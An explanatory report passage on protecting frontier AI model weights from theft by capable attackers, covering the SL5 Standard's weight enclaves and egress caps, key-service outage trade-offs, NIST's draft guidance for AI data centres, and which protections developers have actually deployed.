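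The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* puts training, fine-tuning and interpretability work inside its Weight Enclaves, the guarded zones of a facility that hold the model weights. Researchers would analyse the data there and send out only summaries. All code would need testing and signing before it could run.

Even with signing, a thief might combine approved operations in a harmful way. One approved program might copy a block of weights into a working area, and another might send out that area's contents as results. The standard suggests approving whole sequences of operations, or merging operations into larger units that engineers have checked. It leaves open whether either method would work for training and interpretability research.

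### When the key service is down

Strict control over keys also creates a new way for a service to fail. If the KMS goes down, servers that have already loaded the model normally keep running, because the data key or the readable weights are in their memory, but servers that restart can't load the model again.

If the imaginary developer has 2,000 servers that each restart about once a month, a six-hour KMS outage would put about 17 of them out of action, and customers would probably not notice. But if a power failure restarted all the servers during the outage, the whole service would stop until the KMS was back.

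Training runs need keys more often. A run that reads 5,000 shards over 50 days needs a new data key about every 14 minutes. The developer could fetch keys a day in advance so that a short outage doesn't interrupt training. A thief who got into the machines that read the data could then find 100 data keys instead of one, and the 100 keys would be enough to decrypt 10 TB.

A second KMS at another site would help, but thieves could attack it too. An emergency route that gives out keys without the usual checks would be worse, because a thief could cause an outage to make the developer use it.

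### The SL5 Standard

The *SL5 Standard* shows how much a developer would have to change to withstand the most capable states. Version 0.1, from March 2026, has 43 controls in 10 families. It supplements NIST's general catalogue of security controls and concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes engineers from frontier developers, wants companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

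The standard assumes attackers comparable to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, with budgets of up to $1 billion. It is intended mainly for developers whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. These developers would earn more from internal research than from selling access to the model, so they could more easily accept a network with no outside connections.

The isolated network can cover several sites, joined by encrypted links. Each link needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Weight Enclaves have stricter rules:

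- Each must be in a single facility, with no direct network connection to another Weight Enclave.
- Hardware must cap the rate at which data leave it.
- Anything too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives carried by guards.

The standard does not give a figure for the cap, which depends on the model's size and the expected attackers. It also warns that a cap works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately have to leave.

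These rules conflict with training one model at several sites. If two sites train the imaginary model together and exchange 2 TB of gradients every 10 seconds, they need a link of 1.6 terabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, a single exchange would take 18.5 days. The standard suggests, as a speculative example, that sites doing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could exchange gradients once a day on physical media. That would replace 8,640 daily exchanges with one, and the copies of the model could diverge in between.

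The standard lists this as a major open question. If long-distance encrypted links can be made secure enough against states, the rule might be relaxed. Otherwise, a developer may have to train its best models at one very large site with enough electricity.

Current chips do not meet the standard either. The standard requires AI chips to resist physical attack and to isolate their own memory without relying on the main processor, and NVIDIA promises neither for Blackwell. New hardware features take years to develop, so AI developers would have to ask chipmakers for them well before 2028.

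### NIST's draft for AI data centres

NIST has begun drafting official guidance. The draft, SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidelines. It covers computers, storage and networks, and leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to a related project.

The draft recommends zero trust, which means continuously checking every user, device and program, even inside the network. It also recommends enclaves, detailed logging and human approval for critical actions. Guo and Tomlinson say established standards specifically for AI data centres are lacking, and present the draft as groundwork for such standards.

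They also describe training across several data centres as a growing practice with its own risks, since attackers can target the links. Microsoft already joins distant sites with dedicated optical fibre so that they can train a model together almost in real time. The *SL5 Standard* would forbid this kind of connection between Weight Enclaves.

Following the draft is voluntary for companies, and the public comment period closed on 25 September 2026. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein says that parts of the final version may be included in government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been.

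### What developers have deployed

Developers' public statements often describe what they want to build, which is easy to confuse with what they already use.

| Measure | Public status |
|---|---|
| Two-person approval and egress limits for weights | Anthropic says it uses both |
| Enclaves on NVIDIA chips | On sale and in some commercial use; *CloakLM* says most inference runs without them |
| Enclaves on every chip a frontier developer uses | A goal; several makers' chips lack them |
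| SLIP and CloakLM | Research prototypes |
| Homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation for frontier models | Research on much smaller models |
| SL5 | A preliminary draft standard |

In May 2024, OpenAI called for extending enclave protection to AI chips. The same month, Google DeepMind included "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" in the highest security level of its safety framework. Google's representative said 17 months later that TPUs still lacked this capability. The 2025 design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is also a proposal and doesn't show that Anthropic runs Claude this way.

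The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5. It adds that, without a change of course, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches that level. The institute hosts the task force and has an interest in making the need for SL5 look urgent, but no frontier developer appears to have publicly claimed to have reached it.
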